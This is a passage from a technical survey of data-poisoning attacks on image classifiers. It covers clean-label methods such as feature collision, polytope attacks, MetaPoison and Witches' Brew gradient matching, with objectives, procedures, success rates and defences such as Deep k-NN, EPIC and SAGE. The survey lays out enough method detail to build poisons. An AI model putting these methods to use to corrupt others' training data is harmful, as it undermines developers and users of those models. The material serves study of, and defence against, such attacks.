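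Starting from a clean pretrained network did not reliably protect the victim. In another test, the researchers retrained only the last layer of VGG-Face, a larger network whose other layers had never seen the poison. Poisoning with five copies of a single photograph still worked every time. The cartoon trigger now needed 1,154 poisoned images to reach 93%, but the random pattern needed 11 to exceed 99%. The difficulty of the attack seems to have depended more on how well the existing features detected the trigger than on how many layers the victim trained.

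In this period, the restriction to small models and datasets therefore applied mainly to optimised poison without a trigger. Back-gradient optimisation could not noticeably harm a network trained on 1,000 digits, while a few dozen mislabelled photographs planted a backdoor in a network trained from scratch on hundreds of thousands of faces. But the backdoor attacker had to control the labels and present the trigger later. Even if the trigger pattern is too faint to notice, each poisoned photograph shows one person's face under another person's name, and anyone who knows either of them could spot the error.

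## 2017–2020: Clean-label attacks on transfer learning

By 2017, optimised poison could badly damage a linear model but did almost nothing to a deep network. Transfer learning with a frozen feature extractor puts a linear model on top of a deep network. The resulting classifier is about as accurate as a deep network, but an attacker can predict how it will train almost as easily as with a support vector machine (SVM).

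The frozen extractor turns an image $x$ into a list of features $\varphi(x)$. The classifier's score is $w \cdot \varphi(x) + b$, and training changes only $w$ and $b$. The features of the clean images stay fixed, so the training loss is convex and the Hessian covers only the last layer. InceptionV3, a widely used image network, produces 2,048 features, so with two classes the Hessian has about 4.2 million entries, compared with more than $10^{14}$ for all of ResNet-18.

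The attacker still has to edit pixels, which affect the last layer only through the deep network before it. That network is frozen, so the attacker does not have to predict how its layers will change in training. Backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients through a network's layers, gives the effect of every pixel on every feature.

### Influence functions

In statistics, an influence function estimates how a fitted model would change if one data point counted slightly more or less. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used this tool mainly to find the training examples behind a prediction. If an example $z$ receives a small extra weight $\epsilon$ in training, the model's weights change at the rate

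$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta\, \ell(z; \theta^*)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on that example and $H$ the Hessian of the average training loss. Removing one of $n$ examples amounts to setting $\epsilon = -1/n$. In the earlier example of a model that learns the mean of 100 numbers, the formula predicts that removing a number 5 above the mean lowers the mean by 0.05. The exact answer is 0.0505.

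The same approach shows what happens when an example's pixels change, and again gives the implicit gradient. Koh and Liang point out that their attack is mathematically equivalent to the 2012 attack on SVMs. They applied it to a deep network's features, left the labels unchanged and targeted the loss on a single test image.

To avoid building $H$, they estimated $v = H^{-1}g$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss on the test image. Starting from $v = g$, the method repeatedly picks a random training example $i$ and updates

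$$v \leftarrow g + (I - H_i)\,v$$

where $H_i$ is the Hessian for that example alone. On average, $v$ stops changing when $Hv = g$, which is the equation the attacker wants to solve. (This requires scaling the loss so that it never curves too sharply.) Each update takes about as long as computing one ordinary gradient.

Koh and Liang tested the attack on an InceptionV3 model with all but its last layer frozen, trained on 900 photographs of dogs and 900 of fish. The model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For each of the 591, they tried to flip the prediction by altering a single training image. They moved each pixel a small step in the direction that raised the loss on the test image, retrained the last layer and repeated this 100 times. The prediction flipped for 335 images, or 57%. Altering two training images raised the rate to 77%, and altering ten flipped every prediction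 but one.

The pixels of a poisoned image moved by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class, but its features moved by about the full average distance. This sensitivity lets an attacker do more with an invisible change than they could against a linear model on raw pixels, where such a change hardly moves the image relative to the others.

These results are consistent with Steinhardt and colleagues' bound for the same dog and fish photographs, which limited the error to 10% even with 30% poison. The bound concerns average error, and flipping one prediction out of 600 adds less than 0.2 percentage points. Flipping several predictions at once by altering one training image was possible but harder. In one case, Koh and Liang targeted 30 photographs of Koh's own dog and flipped the predictions for 16 of them. They altered an image that showed both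 a dog and a fish, the training example the model classified with the least confidence.

It is unclear whether such poison could reach a victim. Koh and Liang allowed only changes that disappear when pixel values are rounded to the usual 8 bits, so saving the poisoned image in an ordinary file would restore the original. But Shafahi and colleagues, who repeated the task a year later, describe the limit as 2 levels out of 255, and changes of that size would survive rounding.

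### Feature collision

The influence attack needs the victim's training data and retrains the last layer at every step. In *Poison Frogs!* (2018), Shafahi and colleagues found an attack that needs neither. The attacker chooses a target image $t$, such as a photograph of a fish, and a base image $b$ from the class that the model should output, such as a dog. The poison is the image

$$p = \arg\min_x \; \lVert \varphi(x) - \varphi(t) \rVert^2 + \beta\, \lVert x - b \rVert^2$$

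The first term draws the poison's features towards those of the fish. The second keeps its pixels close to those of the dog, so that a person would still label it "dog". A larger $\beta$ makes the poison look more natural, but its features then match the fish's less closely.

The algorithm starts from the base image and alternates between two steps. The forward step is ordinary gradient descent on the first term, with step size $\lambda$:

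$$\hat{x}_i = x_{i-1} - \lambda\, \nabla_x \lVert \varphi(x_{i-1}) - \varphi(t) \rVert^2$$

The backward step pulls the result part of the way back to the base image:

$$x_i = \frac{\hat{x}_i + \lambda\beta\, b}{1 + \lambda\beta}$$

If a pixel has the value 120 in the base image and the forward step raises it to 130, the backward step with $\lambda\beta = 0.25$ lowers it to 128.

This procedure does not use the last layer. If the poison and the target have nearly the same features, any linear classifier gives them nearly the same score, since the scores differ by at most $\lVert w \rVert \cdot \lVert \varphi(p) - \varphi(t) \rVert$. A classifier that learns to label the poison "dog" will therefore usually label the target "dog" too. Like the KKT attack on linear models from the same year, feature collision avoids the bilevel problem by starting from the desired end state.

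Shafahi and colleagues tested it on InceptionV3 with the same two classes. They ran the 1,099 attacks mentioned earlier, one for each test image, and all succeeded with a single poison. The median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%. The model had misclassified about 0.5% of test images before the attack, so about five of the successes probably needed no poison. Overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, or about two of the 1,099 images including the target, and never by more than 0.4 points.

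They also limited the change to 2 levels per pixel to compare their attack with Koh and Liang's influence attack, which had succeeded 57% of the time. Their success rate stayed at 100%. This suggests that collision is the stronger method, although Koh and Liang describe a tighter limit on their attack.

A single poisoned image among 1,801 training examples rotated the classifier's boundary by 23 degrees on average, measured as the angle between the weight vectors with and without the poison. Most of the rotation happened in the first pass through the data. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the perfect success rate to the classifier having more weights (2,048) than training examples (1,801). Such a linear classifier can fit every training label exactly, including the poison's, if no examples are duplicated.

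This also helps explain why such a large turn did so little harm elsewhere. When there are fewer clean training images than features, part of the poison's feature vector will normally lie in directions where the clean images have no component. Training can change the weights in those directions until the poison gets its label, without changing the clean images' scores. The target shares these directions because its features nearly match the poison's. The directions play much the same role as the always-dark corner pixel in a backdoor attack on handwritten digits, except that the attacker does not have to alter the target.

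All 100 attacks still succeeded when cats were added as a third class, but the last layer then had about 6,100 weights for 2,700 clean training images. Shafahi and colleagues warn that a 100% success rate is not generally achievable in transfer learning, and the attack did much worse under the standardised conditions of a later benchmark.

### When all layers train

In the next tests, Shafahi and colleagues fine-tuned all layers of a scaled-down AlexNet, an early deep image network, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They call this "end-to-end training", but the network started from weights already trained on clean data and then trained for ten more passes at a low step size.

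An initial attempt to get an airplane classified as a frog with one poisoned frog image failed. Retraining returned the poison's features to the frog class, and the last layer's decision boundary turned by only a fraction of a degree. Feature collision exploits flaws in the early layers that give a frog image with slightly altered pixels features similar to an airplane's. When those layers can change, training on the correctly labelled poison repairs the flaws.

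To make the repair harder, the attacker blends a faint copy of the target into each base image before optimising it:

$$b \leftarrow 0.3\,t + 0.7\,b$$

The early layers cannot easily learn to ignore something that is actually in the picture. The attacker also makes about 50 poisons from 50 different base images, so no single correction to the features separates them all from the target. Retraining again left the boundary where it was, but this time it moved the target's features among those of the attacker's class.

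With 50 poisons, the attack made the network classify a bird as a dog in about 60% of 30 trials. For airplanes and frogs, the rate was 53% on randomly chosen targets and 70% on the 50 airplanes that the clean network had classified correctly with the least confidence, so an attacker who can choose among several targets has an advantage. For one target, Shafahi and colleagues also removed one component of the attack at a time, and it failed without the overlay, without the feature optimisation or with only one base image.

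The overlay makes these images look much less clean than the ones used against InceptionV3. At 30% opacity, a pixel can change by up to 76 levels where a bright target covers a dark base. The researchers did not test the images on people, but they judged that someone who did not know the target would probably still label the small images correctly, and that some of the poisoned frogs looked less clean than the dogs.

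### Attackers with partial knowledge

*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) appeared slightly before *Poison Frogs!* and shares two of its authors. It introduced StingRay, an attack built for a wider range of models. The paper describes an attacker by which features, learning algorithm and training examples ("instances") the attacker knows, and which features the attacker can change ("leverage"). The initials give this attacker model its name, FAIL.

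StingRay picks training examples that already have the desired label and lie close to the target in feature space. It then makes each one a little more like the target, discards any that would noticeably harm other predictions, and continues until the attacker's own model misclassifies the target. Suciu and colleagues tried it on four systems, first with an attacker who knew the victim's model and data:

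| System | Model | Average poison count | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | Small convolutional network | 16 | 70% |
| Android malware | Linear SVM | 77 | 50% |
| Predicting which software flaws attackers will exploit | Linear SVM | 7 | 6% |
| Predicting which organisations will suffer a data breach | Random forest | 18 | 34% |

The attack on photographs succeeded with all layers training and 16 poisons, apparently a better result than Shafahi and colleagues got with 50. But this attacker could place the poison in the small batches used to update an already trained network, and the poison made up 12.5% to 100% of each batch. Shafahi and colleagues considered this much control unrealistic. In their own test, they had no influence over the batches, and the poison was about 0.1% of the training set.

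The malware test gives unusually good evidence that the labels would have stayed clean. To make a malicious app pass as harmless, the attacker added some of its features, such as permission requests, to harmless apps. Suciu and colleagues built working apps of this kind and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus engines. Of the 11,847 built from apps that VirusTotal still considered harmless, 10,536 (89%) were also labeled harmless.

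Limiting the attacker's knowledge weakened the attack on malware detection much more than the attack on image recognition. For photographs, success stayed between 62% and 78% whether the attacker had a different architecture, different training images or only the central part of each picture. For malware, an attacker who knew 60% of the features succeeded 12% of the time, and one who knew 20% succeeded 3% of the time. Limited control also mattered. The attack on exploit prediction could change only Twitter posts about a flaw, not the features taken from public databases, and it nearly always failed.

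### Surrounding the target

Feature collision depends on the attacker having the victim's feature extractor. A poison that matches the target in one network's feature space may lie far from it in another's, even if both networks were trained on the same images. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, first tried making the poison collide with the target in many surrogate models at once. This imposes thousands of conditions on each image, and the optimisation tended to meet them by making the target visible in the poison image. In one example, an almost complete fish appeared in a photograph of a hook.

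Their own attack, Convex Polytope, sets a looser condition. The target's features only have to be a weighted average of the features of several poisons:

$$\varphi(t) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j\, \varphi(p_j), \qquad c_j \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j = 1$$

The target lies inside the shape that has the poisons at its corners, so it is a weighted average of them. A linear classifier's score for a weighted average of points is the same weighted average of their scores, so if every poison scores on the "ship" side of the boundary, the target must too. Zhu and colleagues also proved the converse, that if the target is outside the shape, some linear classifier labels all the poisons "ship" and the target something else.

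Five poisons can enclose at most a four-dimensional shape in a feature space with hundreds of dimensions, so the target will hardly ever lie exactly inside it in a network the attacker has not seen. The attack minimises the total distance between the target and the shape across all the surrogate models, and relies on the classifier leaving some margin around the poisons. Each surrogate also uses dropout, which randomly switches off some of its neurons at every step, so the poisons have to work on many slightly different versions of each network.

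Zhu and colleagues used 18 surrogate networks, three for each of six architectures, trained on 48,000 CIFAR-10 images. The victim froze a network trained on the same images and fitted a new last layer to 500 other images. Five of the 500 (1%) were poisoned images of ships, in which each pixel could change by at most about a tenth of the brightness range (ε of about 25). The attacker wanted the victim's network to classify a particular frog image as a ship, and the test was repeated for 50 frog images. Feature collision never succeeded more than half the time against any of eight victim networks. Convex Polytope succeeded close to half the time or more against most of them, including networks whose architecture no surrogate shared.

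In *Bullseye Polytope*, Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) noticed a weakness in this objective. The loss is zero as soon as the target is inside the shape, so the optimisation does not move it any further in. Suppose there are only two features and the poisons lie at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). A target at (0.1, 0.1) is inside the triangle, but a relative shift of just over 0.1 in another network could put it outside. At the centre, (1.33, 1.33), it would stay inside after any shift of less than about 0.94.

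Bullseye Polytope therefore fixes every weight $c_j$ at $1/k$, which pulls the target towards the centre. This also removes the search for the best weights, the slowest part of the computation, and cut the time to make five poisons from 1,002 minutes to 47. Averaging over three random dropout patterns at each step raised the success rate by about 7 points with a frozen extractor. Aghakhani and colleagues checked that centring was the reason the attack worked better by fixing the weights at various unequal values. The more unequal the weights were, the less well the attack generally worked.

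The amount of visible change mattered more here than in the attack on a known extractor. With five poisons, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 4.5% of the time at an ε of about 2.5, 33% at about 8 and 42.5% at about 25, with little improvement beyond that. With ten poisons, the success rate at an ε of about 25 rose to 58%. Feature collision had succeeded every time with ε = 2 on InceptionV3, but that network takes much larger images, which give the attacker more pixels to adjust.

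The victim models also classified only about 84% of the poisons as ships, so they often failed to meet the condition that every poison be classified under its own label.

Both polytope attacks depended heavily on surrogates trained on the same images as the victim's extractor. When Aghakhani and colleagues trained the surrogates and the extractor on separate halves of the data, both attacks' success rates fell to 20–25%. Even then, both halves came from the same dataset and showed the same ten classes.

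When the victim fine-tuned all layers, matching only the last layer's features worked less than 5% of the time. Zhu and colleagues therefore placed poisons around the target in the feature spaces of several layers at once, which raised success above 60% on the architectures they had used as surrogates. Bullseye Polytope with averaged dropout raised success by about 27 points across eight victim networks compared with Convex Polytope. Neither attack did well against GoogLeNet when the surrogates did not include its architecture. The victims fine-tuned on only 500 images, which probably changed their features less than a longer run on more data would have.

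All the attacks so far, except the one on Koh's dog, were designed for a single image. But an attacker who wants a camera to misidentify a certain car does not know in advance exactly what photograph the camera will take. Aghakhani and colleagues averaged the features of five photographs of a car from different angles and surrounded that average with poisons. With a frozen extractor and still only five poisons, the model misclassified about 50% of photographs from angles the attacker had not used, over 16 percentage points more than when the poisons were designed for one photograph.

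### Attacks on reused encoders

Transfer learning has become more common since these attacks appeared. De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024) argue in *Have You Poisoned My Data?* that it is becoming the usual way to apply deep learning, because few developers can afford to train a large model from scratch and companies such as Meta publish trained ones. Developers can reuse these models as encoders, or feature extractors.

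The theory behind feature collision doesn't depend on the encoder's size. The white-box assumption is realistic when the encoder is public, because an attacker who guesses which encoder the victim uses can download the same weights. The other conditions of the 2018 experiment are less certain to hold. For example, a victim with many more training images than features can't fit every label exactly, so the poison has to compete with clean data.

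Recent tests still use small models and images. Xu, Zhang and colleagues tested several attacks, including feature collision and Bullseye Polytope, in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025). For these two, they froze a network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and fitted a new last layer to 2,500 CIFAR-10 images. Across the study, average success rates hid large differences between targets. In some comparisons, attacks succeeded 94% of the time on images that a clean model often misclassified during its training, but only 47% of the time on those it nearly always got right. This fits the higher success rate on low-confidence airplanes in 2018, and it means that a published average is a poor guide to the risk to any one image.

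The position of poison in feature space can reveal it. In 2017, Koh and Liang suggested that a defender might detect their poison this way. A later defence, Deep k-NN, removes a training image if most of its nearest neighbours in feature space have a different label. Aghakhani and colleagues found that Deep k-NN had to discard 5% of the training data to stop Bullseye Polytope completely, and that only a fifth of the discarded data was poison. The defence could also fail if the attacker added more poisons than there were clean images of the target's class.

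De Gaspari and colleagues compare each image with the average of every class at many depths of the network, and discard it if the closest average belongs to a class other than its label. This catches images that have moved towards the target's class, as a poison must do to work. In their tests, most poisons that escaped this filter would not have worked anyway. *SAGE* compares images with a small set that an expert verified as clean or poisoned. On CIFAR-10 it found at least 480 of 500 poisons, including those made by feature collision and Bullseye Polytope, and cut the attacks' success rate to 5% or less while discarding under 2% of the data.

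Obtaining verified poisons may be the harder part, because people are bad at recognising them. *SAGE* cites a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisons with altered pixels and correct labels.

An attacker can also poison the encoder's training data. *TraceGuard* (2026) examines such attacks on models that learn from pairs of images and text, along with attacks on later fine-tuning. Poisoning the encoder could affect everyone who reuses it, but the attacker no longer has fixed features to target.

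## 2020–2021: Image models trained from scratch

A network trained from scratch has no fixed features for an attacker to target, but two clean-label attacks published in 2020 worked anyway. *MetaPoison* returned to the bilevel problem and approximated it well enough to poison networks trained on CIFAR-10. *Witches' Brew* replaced the approximation with a condition on gradients that took much less computation, and succeeded on ImageNet. All five *MetaPoison* researchers also worked on *Witches' Brew*.

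### MetaPoison: looking two steps ahead

Back-gradient optimisation had followed the poison's effect through at least 60 training steps of a single deep network. Huang and colleagues followed it through two. A surrogate network with weights $\theta_0$ takes two ordinary steps on the clean and poisoned data:

$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(D \cup P; \theta_0), \qquad \theta_2 = \theta_1 - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(D \cup P; \theta_1)$$

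The attacker then changes the poison's pixels in the direction that lowers $L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2)$, the loss for giving the target image the wrong label.

Looking two training steps ahead captures only a small part of the poison's total effect on one network. Huang and colleagues argue that a longer, more exact calculation would not help much, because it would describe a training run that the victim will never repeat. In their tests, looking one step ahead produced clearly weaker poison, two to nine steps worked about equally well, and twelve worked slightly better.

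The rest of the method is designed to make the poison work at any point in any training run. The attacker keeps 24 surrogate networks at staggered stages of training, each one epoch (a pass through the data) apart. The attacker simulates two training steps on each surrogate, averages the resulting adversarial losses, and adjusts the pixels to lower the average. Each surrogate then trains normally for another epoch, or restarts from new random weights if it has reached the last stage. The attacker repeats this cycle 60 times. Success rose with the number of surrogates and levelled off at around 24. Restarting mattered less, raising the success rate from 51% to 60%.

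Training on the poison once changes a network little. In one test, Huang and colleagues measured an adversarial loss that is negative when the network gives the attacker's answer. Two training steps after the finished poison was introduced, the surrogates' average loss was about 4, compared with about 9 at the start of the poison's optimisation. A loss of 4 still means that the target is classified correctly, but a victim network trains on the poison in every epoch, and the small effects accumulate.

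Huang and colleagues then poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, or 500 images, and trained victims from new random weights. For each pair of classes they chose ten target images and trained six victims per target. The success rate was 40–90% across the architectures and class pairs they tried. Poison made by feature collision never worked. The attacker could shift an image's colours slightly and then change each pixel by up to ε = 8, which is a little more than a plain perturbation bound allows.

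Huang and colleagues mostly trained the victim networks without data augmentation, the random cropping and flipping that developers routinely apply to images. Their 20-layer network reached only about 80% accuracy with or without poison, while the networks in most later tests on CIFAR-10 reached 92–95%. Adding augmentation to the victim's training lowered the attack's success rate somewhat.

Success also depended heavily on chance. With 0.5% of the training data poisoned, the final adversarial loss for one target hovered around zero across 72 training runs, so the same poisoned dataset could work on one victim model and fail on another that differed only in its random seed. Success varied widely between target images of the same class, too.

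The attack can work even if the victim collects only some of the poisoned images. In fact, 500 images picked from a set of 5,000 designed together worked better than a set of only 500 designed together. Huang and colleagues suggest that the larger set is easier to optimise. Their main results come from such subsets, so an attacker who prepared only 500 images might do worse.

They also tried the attack on Cloud AutoML, Google's commercial training service. They uploaded CIFAR-10 with poison designed for their own 20-layer network, without knowing anything about the service's model. With 0.5% of the images poisoned, the service's models gave the attacker's answer more than 15% of the time. That figure comes from only a few successes among 20 models, two for each of ten targets. It still shows that the poison could transfer to a commercial system, though one trained on a small academic dataset.

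### Gradient matching

Suppose an attacker wants a network to classify a certain otter as a Labrador. If the training set included the otter's photograph labelled "Labrador", its gradient would move the weights towards that wrong answer in every epoch. The clean-label attacker in *Witches' Brew*, who cannot add mislabelled images, instead alters real photographs of Labradors so that together they move the weights in nearly the same direction.

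The gradient that would give the target image $x_t$ the attacker's label $y_{\text{adv}}$ is

$$g_t = \nabla_\theta\, \ell(x_t, y_{\text{adv}}; \theta)$$

and the combined gradient of the poison is

$$g_p = \sum_{i} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(x_i + \delta_i, y_i; \theta)$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change to the $i$-th poisoned image and $y_i$ its true label. Geiping and colleagues choose the changes to minimise

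$$\mathcal{B} = 1 - \frac{g_t \cdot g_p}{\lVert g_t \rVert\, \lVert g_p \rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so $\mathcal{B}$ is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are perpendicular and 2 if they point in opposite directions. For a network with two weights, $g_t = (3, 4)$ and $g_p = (4, 3)$ give a cosine of 24/25, so $\mathcal{B} = 0.04$. Doubling $g_p$ to $(8, 6)$ leaves $\mathcal{B}$ unchanged, because it depends only on the directions of the gradients. Ignoring size helps because the size of a gradient varies enormously during training, and the poison could never match it at every stage.

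The full procedure is short:

1. Take a network already trained on clean data and keep its weights fixed.
2. Choose some training images from the class the victim should output, and give each a random change within the perturbation bound.
3. Randomly crop, shift and sometimes mirror these images, as a victim would.
4. Compute $\mathcal{B}$, move the pixels to reduce it, and cut back any change that exceeds ε.
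5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until they have run 250 times.
6. Run the whole optimisation from eight random starts and keep the poison with the lowest $\mathcal{B}$.

$\mathcal{B}$ includes the weights of every layer, whereas feature collision uses only the features entering the last layer. During the optimisation, the attacker never trains on the poison and needs only the part of the dataset that will be poisoned.

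Step 3 made the attack practical. On CIFAR-10, with 1% poison and ε = 16, the attack without this step succeeded in every trial when the victim did not augment its data, but in only 32.5% of trials when it did. Adding the step raised the success rate against an augmenting victim to 91%. That rate fell to 40% with 50 optimisation steps instead of 250, and to 61% when the attack matched the length of the gradients as well as their direction, although matching both worked better on very narrow networks.

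### When alignment is enough

Geiping and colleagues also derived a condition under which ordinary training lowers the attacker's loss. Let $\gamma_k$ be the angle between $\nabla L_{\text{adv}}$ and $\nabla L_{\text{train}}$ at training step $k$, and let $\alpha_k$ be the step size. Assume that the gradient of $L_{\text{adv}}$ never changes more than $\kappa$ times as fast as the weights do. A step against the training gradient should then lower $L_{\text{adv}}$ by about

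$$\alpha_k\, \lVert \nabla L_{\text{adv}} \rVert\, \lVert \nabla L_{\text{train}} \rVert \cos\gamma_k$$

while the curvature of the loss can add back at most $\alpha_k^2\, \kappa\, \lVert \nabla L_{\text{train}} \rVert^2$. The gain outweighs the possible loss if

$$\alpha_k\, \kappa < \beta \cos\gamma_k\, \frac{\lVert \nabla L_{\text{adv}} \rVert}{\lVert \nabla L_{\text{train}} \rVert}$$

for some fixed $\beta < 1$. (The published proposition has the last fraction upside down, but the proof has it the right way round.) The victim only means to reduce the training loss, but every step that meets this condition also brings the target closer to the wrong label.

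According to the second half of the proposition, the gradient of $L_{\text{adv}}$ shrinks to zero as training continues if $\cos\gamma_k$ eventually stays above some fixed positive number and $L_{\text{adv}}$ is bounded below. This also requires that the step sizes do not shrink too fast, a condition the paper does not state.

The assumption about $\cos\gamma_k$ is very strong. The attacker aligns the gradients only at the weights of the clean pretrained network, while the victim's network passes through thousands of other sets of weights during training. The assumption also concerns the gradient of the whole training loss, which includes far more clean images than poisoned ones. And a gradient of zero does not guarantee a low adversarial loss, because the weights may settle in a flat region where the network still classifies the target correctly.

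The better support comes from a measurement by Geiping and colleagues, who trained one ResNet-18 on poisoned data and another on clean data, and recorded the average cosine between $\nabla L_{\text{adv}}$ and the gradient of each training batch. The cosine was positive for both networks early on. It later turned negative for the clean network, so that normal training worked against the attacker, but stayed positive for the poisoned one until the end. The alignment therefore carried over to weights the attacker had never seen, although the proposition does not explain why.

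### Cost and success on CIFAR-10

Geiping and colleagues estimated the cost of MetaPoison in epochs of ordinary training. Each look-ahead step in practice runs through the whole dataset, so one update of the poison involves two look-ahead epochs and one normal epoch per surrogate. Computing gradients back through them doubles the cost. With 60 updates and 24 surrogates, this makes

$$3 \times 2 \times 60 \times 24 = 8{,}640$$

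epochs. Bringing the surrogates to their different starting stages adds $0 + 1 + \dots + 23$ epochs. The paper gives this sum as 253 and the total as 8,893, but the sum is actually 276 and the total 8,916. The slip makes no practical difference.

This is practical for CIFAR-10, where Huang and colleagues made 500 poisons in about six hours on one graphics processor (GPU). ImageNet has many more images, and they are much larger. Geiping and colleagues estimated that MetaPoison would need over 500 GPU days to poison it for ResNet-18, which works out at about 80 minutes per epoch. Gradient matching took less than four GPU hours, at least 3,000 times less, partly because the attacker can use a publicly available pretrained network instead of training an ImageNet classifier.

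The attack that needed less computation was also more effective. To compare it with other attacks, Geiping and colleagues put the objectives of feature collision and Bullseye Polytope into their own procedure, with the same data augmentation and restarts, and ran MetaPoison from its original code. For each of ten targets, they poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 and trained eight victim models on the poisoned dataset.

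| Attack | Six-layer network, ε = 32 | ResNet-18, ε = 16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient matching | 86% | 90% |
| MetaPoison | 35% | 42.5% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 79% | 3.75% |
| Feature collision | 52.5% | 1.25% |

The feature-based attacks did fairly well on the shallow network but almost never worked on the deeper one, so success on a small network trained from scratch is weak evidence that an attack will work on a larger one. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to MetaPoison, whose designers had tuned it for ε = 8 with colour changes. It did worse at ε = 32 than at ε = 16, so its result for the six-layer network is from ε = 16.

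The average of 90% also depends on which targets the researchers happened to draw. Xu and colleagues ran gradient matching on 100 CIFAR-10 photographs of planes, with each of the nine other classes as the wrong label and eight victims per combination. The average success rate was 79%. The attack worked on every victim in 59% of the 900 combinations, but less than 40% of the time in 17% of them. The choice of target mattered more when there was less poison. For photographs of dogs, the attack succeeded almost every time with 1% poison. With 0.1%, or 50 images, it succeeded 66% of the time on the images that were hardest for a clean network to classify during training and 26% of the time on the easiest.

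Attacking several target images at once was much harder. With 1% of the training data poisoned, Geiping and colleagues made the network misclassify a single target as intended 90% of the time, but their success rate fell to 65% for two targets and 36% for four. The targets were unrelated photographs, so each needed its own share of the poison. With 16 targets, the success rate was only 18%, even with 4% of the data poisoned.

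### ImageNet and the claim of industrial scale

The full title of *Witches' Brew* describes its data poisoning as "industrial scale". In an appendix, Geiping and colleagues say earlier attacks were limited to settings such as support vector machines, transfer learning and toy architectures. They attacked standard networks trained from scratch on all of ImageNet, with data augmentation and the usual training settings.

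The ImageNet tests used only one victim model for each of ten targets because training takes so long. The 80% success rate on ResNet-18, at a poisoning rate of 0.05% and ε = 8, therefore means eight successes in ten attempts, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 97%. The attack clearly works on networks of this size, but ten runs are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. It also worked on other popular architectures, including the 50-layer ResNet-50, at a poisoning rate of 0.1% and ε = 16.

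A poisoning rate of 0.05% on ImageNet amounts to about 640 photographs, all from a single class. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so an average class makes up 0.1% of the dataset. The attacker therefore altered about half of the photographs in the class the victim model was meant to output, such as "Labrador retriever". At a rate of 0.1%, the attacker altered practically all of them. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes, so the 1% rate used there corresponds to a tenth of a class. At 0.05%, the ImageNet attack altered five times as large a share of a class as the CIFAR-10 attack, even though its poisoning rate was 20 times lower.

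Someone who posts altered photographs online and waits for a developer to collect them would struggle to supply half of a common class. A person inside the developer's organisation, or the main supplier of images for a rare class, might be able to. Geiping and colleagues considered a victim who collects only some of the posted images. On ImageNet, the attack succeeded in all five runs when they removed a random half of the victim's training data, and in three of five when they removed 70%. But they removed clean and poisoned images at the same rate, so the poison's share of its class did not fall.

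Huang and colleagues had already noticed that class size limits the amount of poison, and tried spreading it across all ten classes of CIFAR-10. The attack then succeeded 40–50% of the time, but it required poisoning 10% of the dataset.

Geiping and colleagues also tested their attack on Cloud AutoML, using their first test case, the otter and the Labradors, and poison designed on a pretrained ResNet-18. The service accepted only a million images, so they uploaded up to 950 per class. They poisoned 0.1% of the images, which again amounts to roughly the whole Labrador class, and with ε = 32 they changed those images more than in any of their other ImageNet tests. The service's five models reached 69% accuracy on clean images. One of them gave the attacker's label as its top prediction, and the other four had it among their top five. MetaPoison's test on the same service used a much smaller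 dataset but covered ten targets, so it is better evidence of how often such an attack succeeds.

The phrase "industrial scale" fairly describes the dataset, the networks and the small amount of computation, but not the attacker's access to the data. The victims were developers who trained on the data they received without checking it for poison.

### Filtering out the poison

Geiping and colleagues tested a filter that removes outliers in feature space and found it hardly better than chance. In a CIFAR-10 test, removing 500 images took out 248 poisons, compared with the 200 expected from random removal. Gradient matching does not push the poison's features towards the target, so the poisoned images lie among the clean ones of their class. The large number of poisons also made them hard to detect as outliers. They made up 4% of the training set, but 2,000 of the 5,000 images in their class.

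A later defence filters training images by their gradients instead. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) searched among 500 gradient-matching poisons for the smallest group that could carry out the attack alone. When the victim trained from scratch, this was only about 8%, or 40 images. The perturbation bound was too tight to bring the other images' gradients close enough to the target's. The 40 effective poisons had gradients unlike those of their own class, and also unlike one another because each had started from a different photograph. Their loss was not unusually high or their confidence unusually low, so filters based on those measures discarded mostly clean images. The paper's defence, EPIC, repeatedly picks representative examples of each class during training, assigns every other example to the representative with the nearest gradient, and drops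 representatives with no examples assigned to them.

*SAGE* tests several filters against gradient matching. The researchers poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, trained ResNet-18 from scratch and varied ε between 8 and 22.

| Defence | Attack success | Images removed (of 50,000) | Poisons among them (of 500) | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75–100% | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| Deep k-NN | 5–10% | 205–242 | 19–56 | 90% |
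| EPIC | 5–10% | 19,405–20,174 | 57–60 | 88% |
| *SAGE* | 0–5% | 827–897 | 480–496 | 90% |

EPIC discarded about 40% of the dataset but only 12% of the poisoned images, so discarding 40% at random would have removed about three times as many of them. Yet the attack mostly failed, which makes sense if, as Yang and colleagues claim, only a few dozen poisoned images matter and EPIC removes those.

Deep k-NN removed less than 0.5% of the images, almost certainly too few to explain the five-point fall in accuracy. The defended networks probably differed from the undefended ones in some other way, such as the training settings, and this may have weakened the attack too. The comparison between defences is therefore more informative than the size of the drop from 75–100%. *SAGE* did best in that comparison, finding nearly all the poison with a verified set of only 20 clean and two poisoned images.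 However, an attacker who knew of the method could try to make the poisons less similar to one another.

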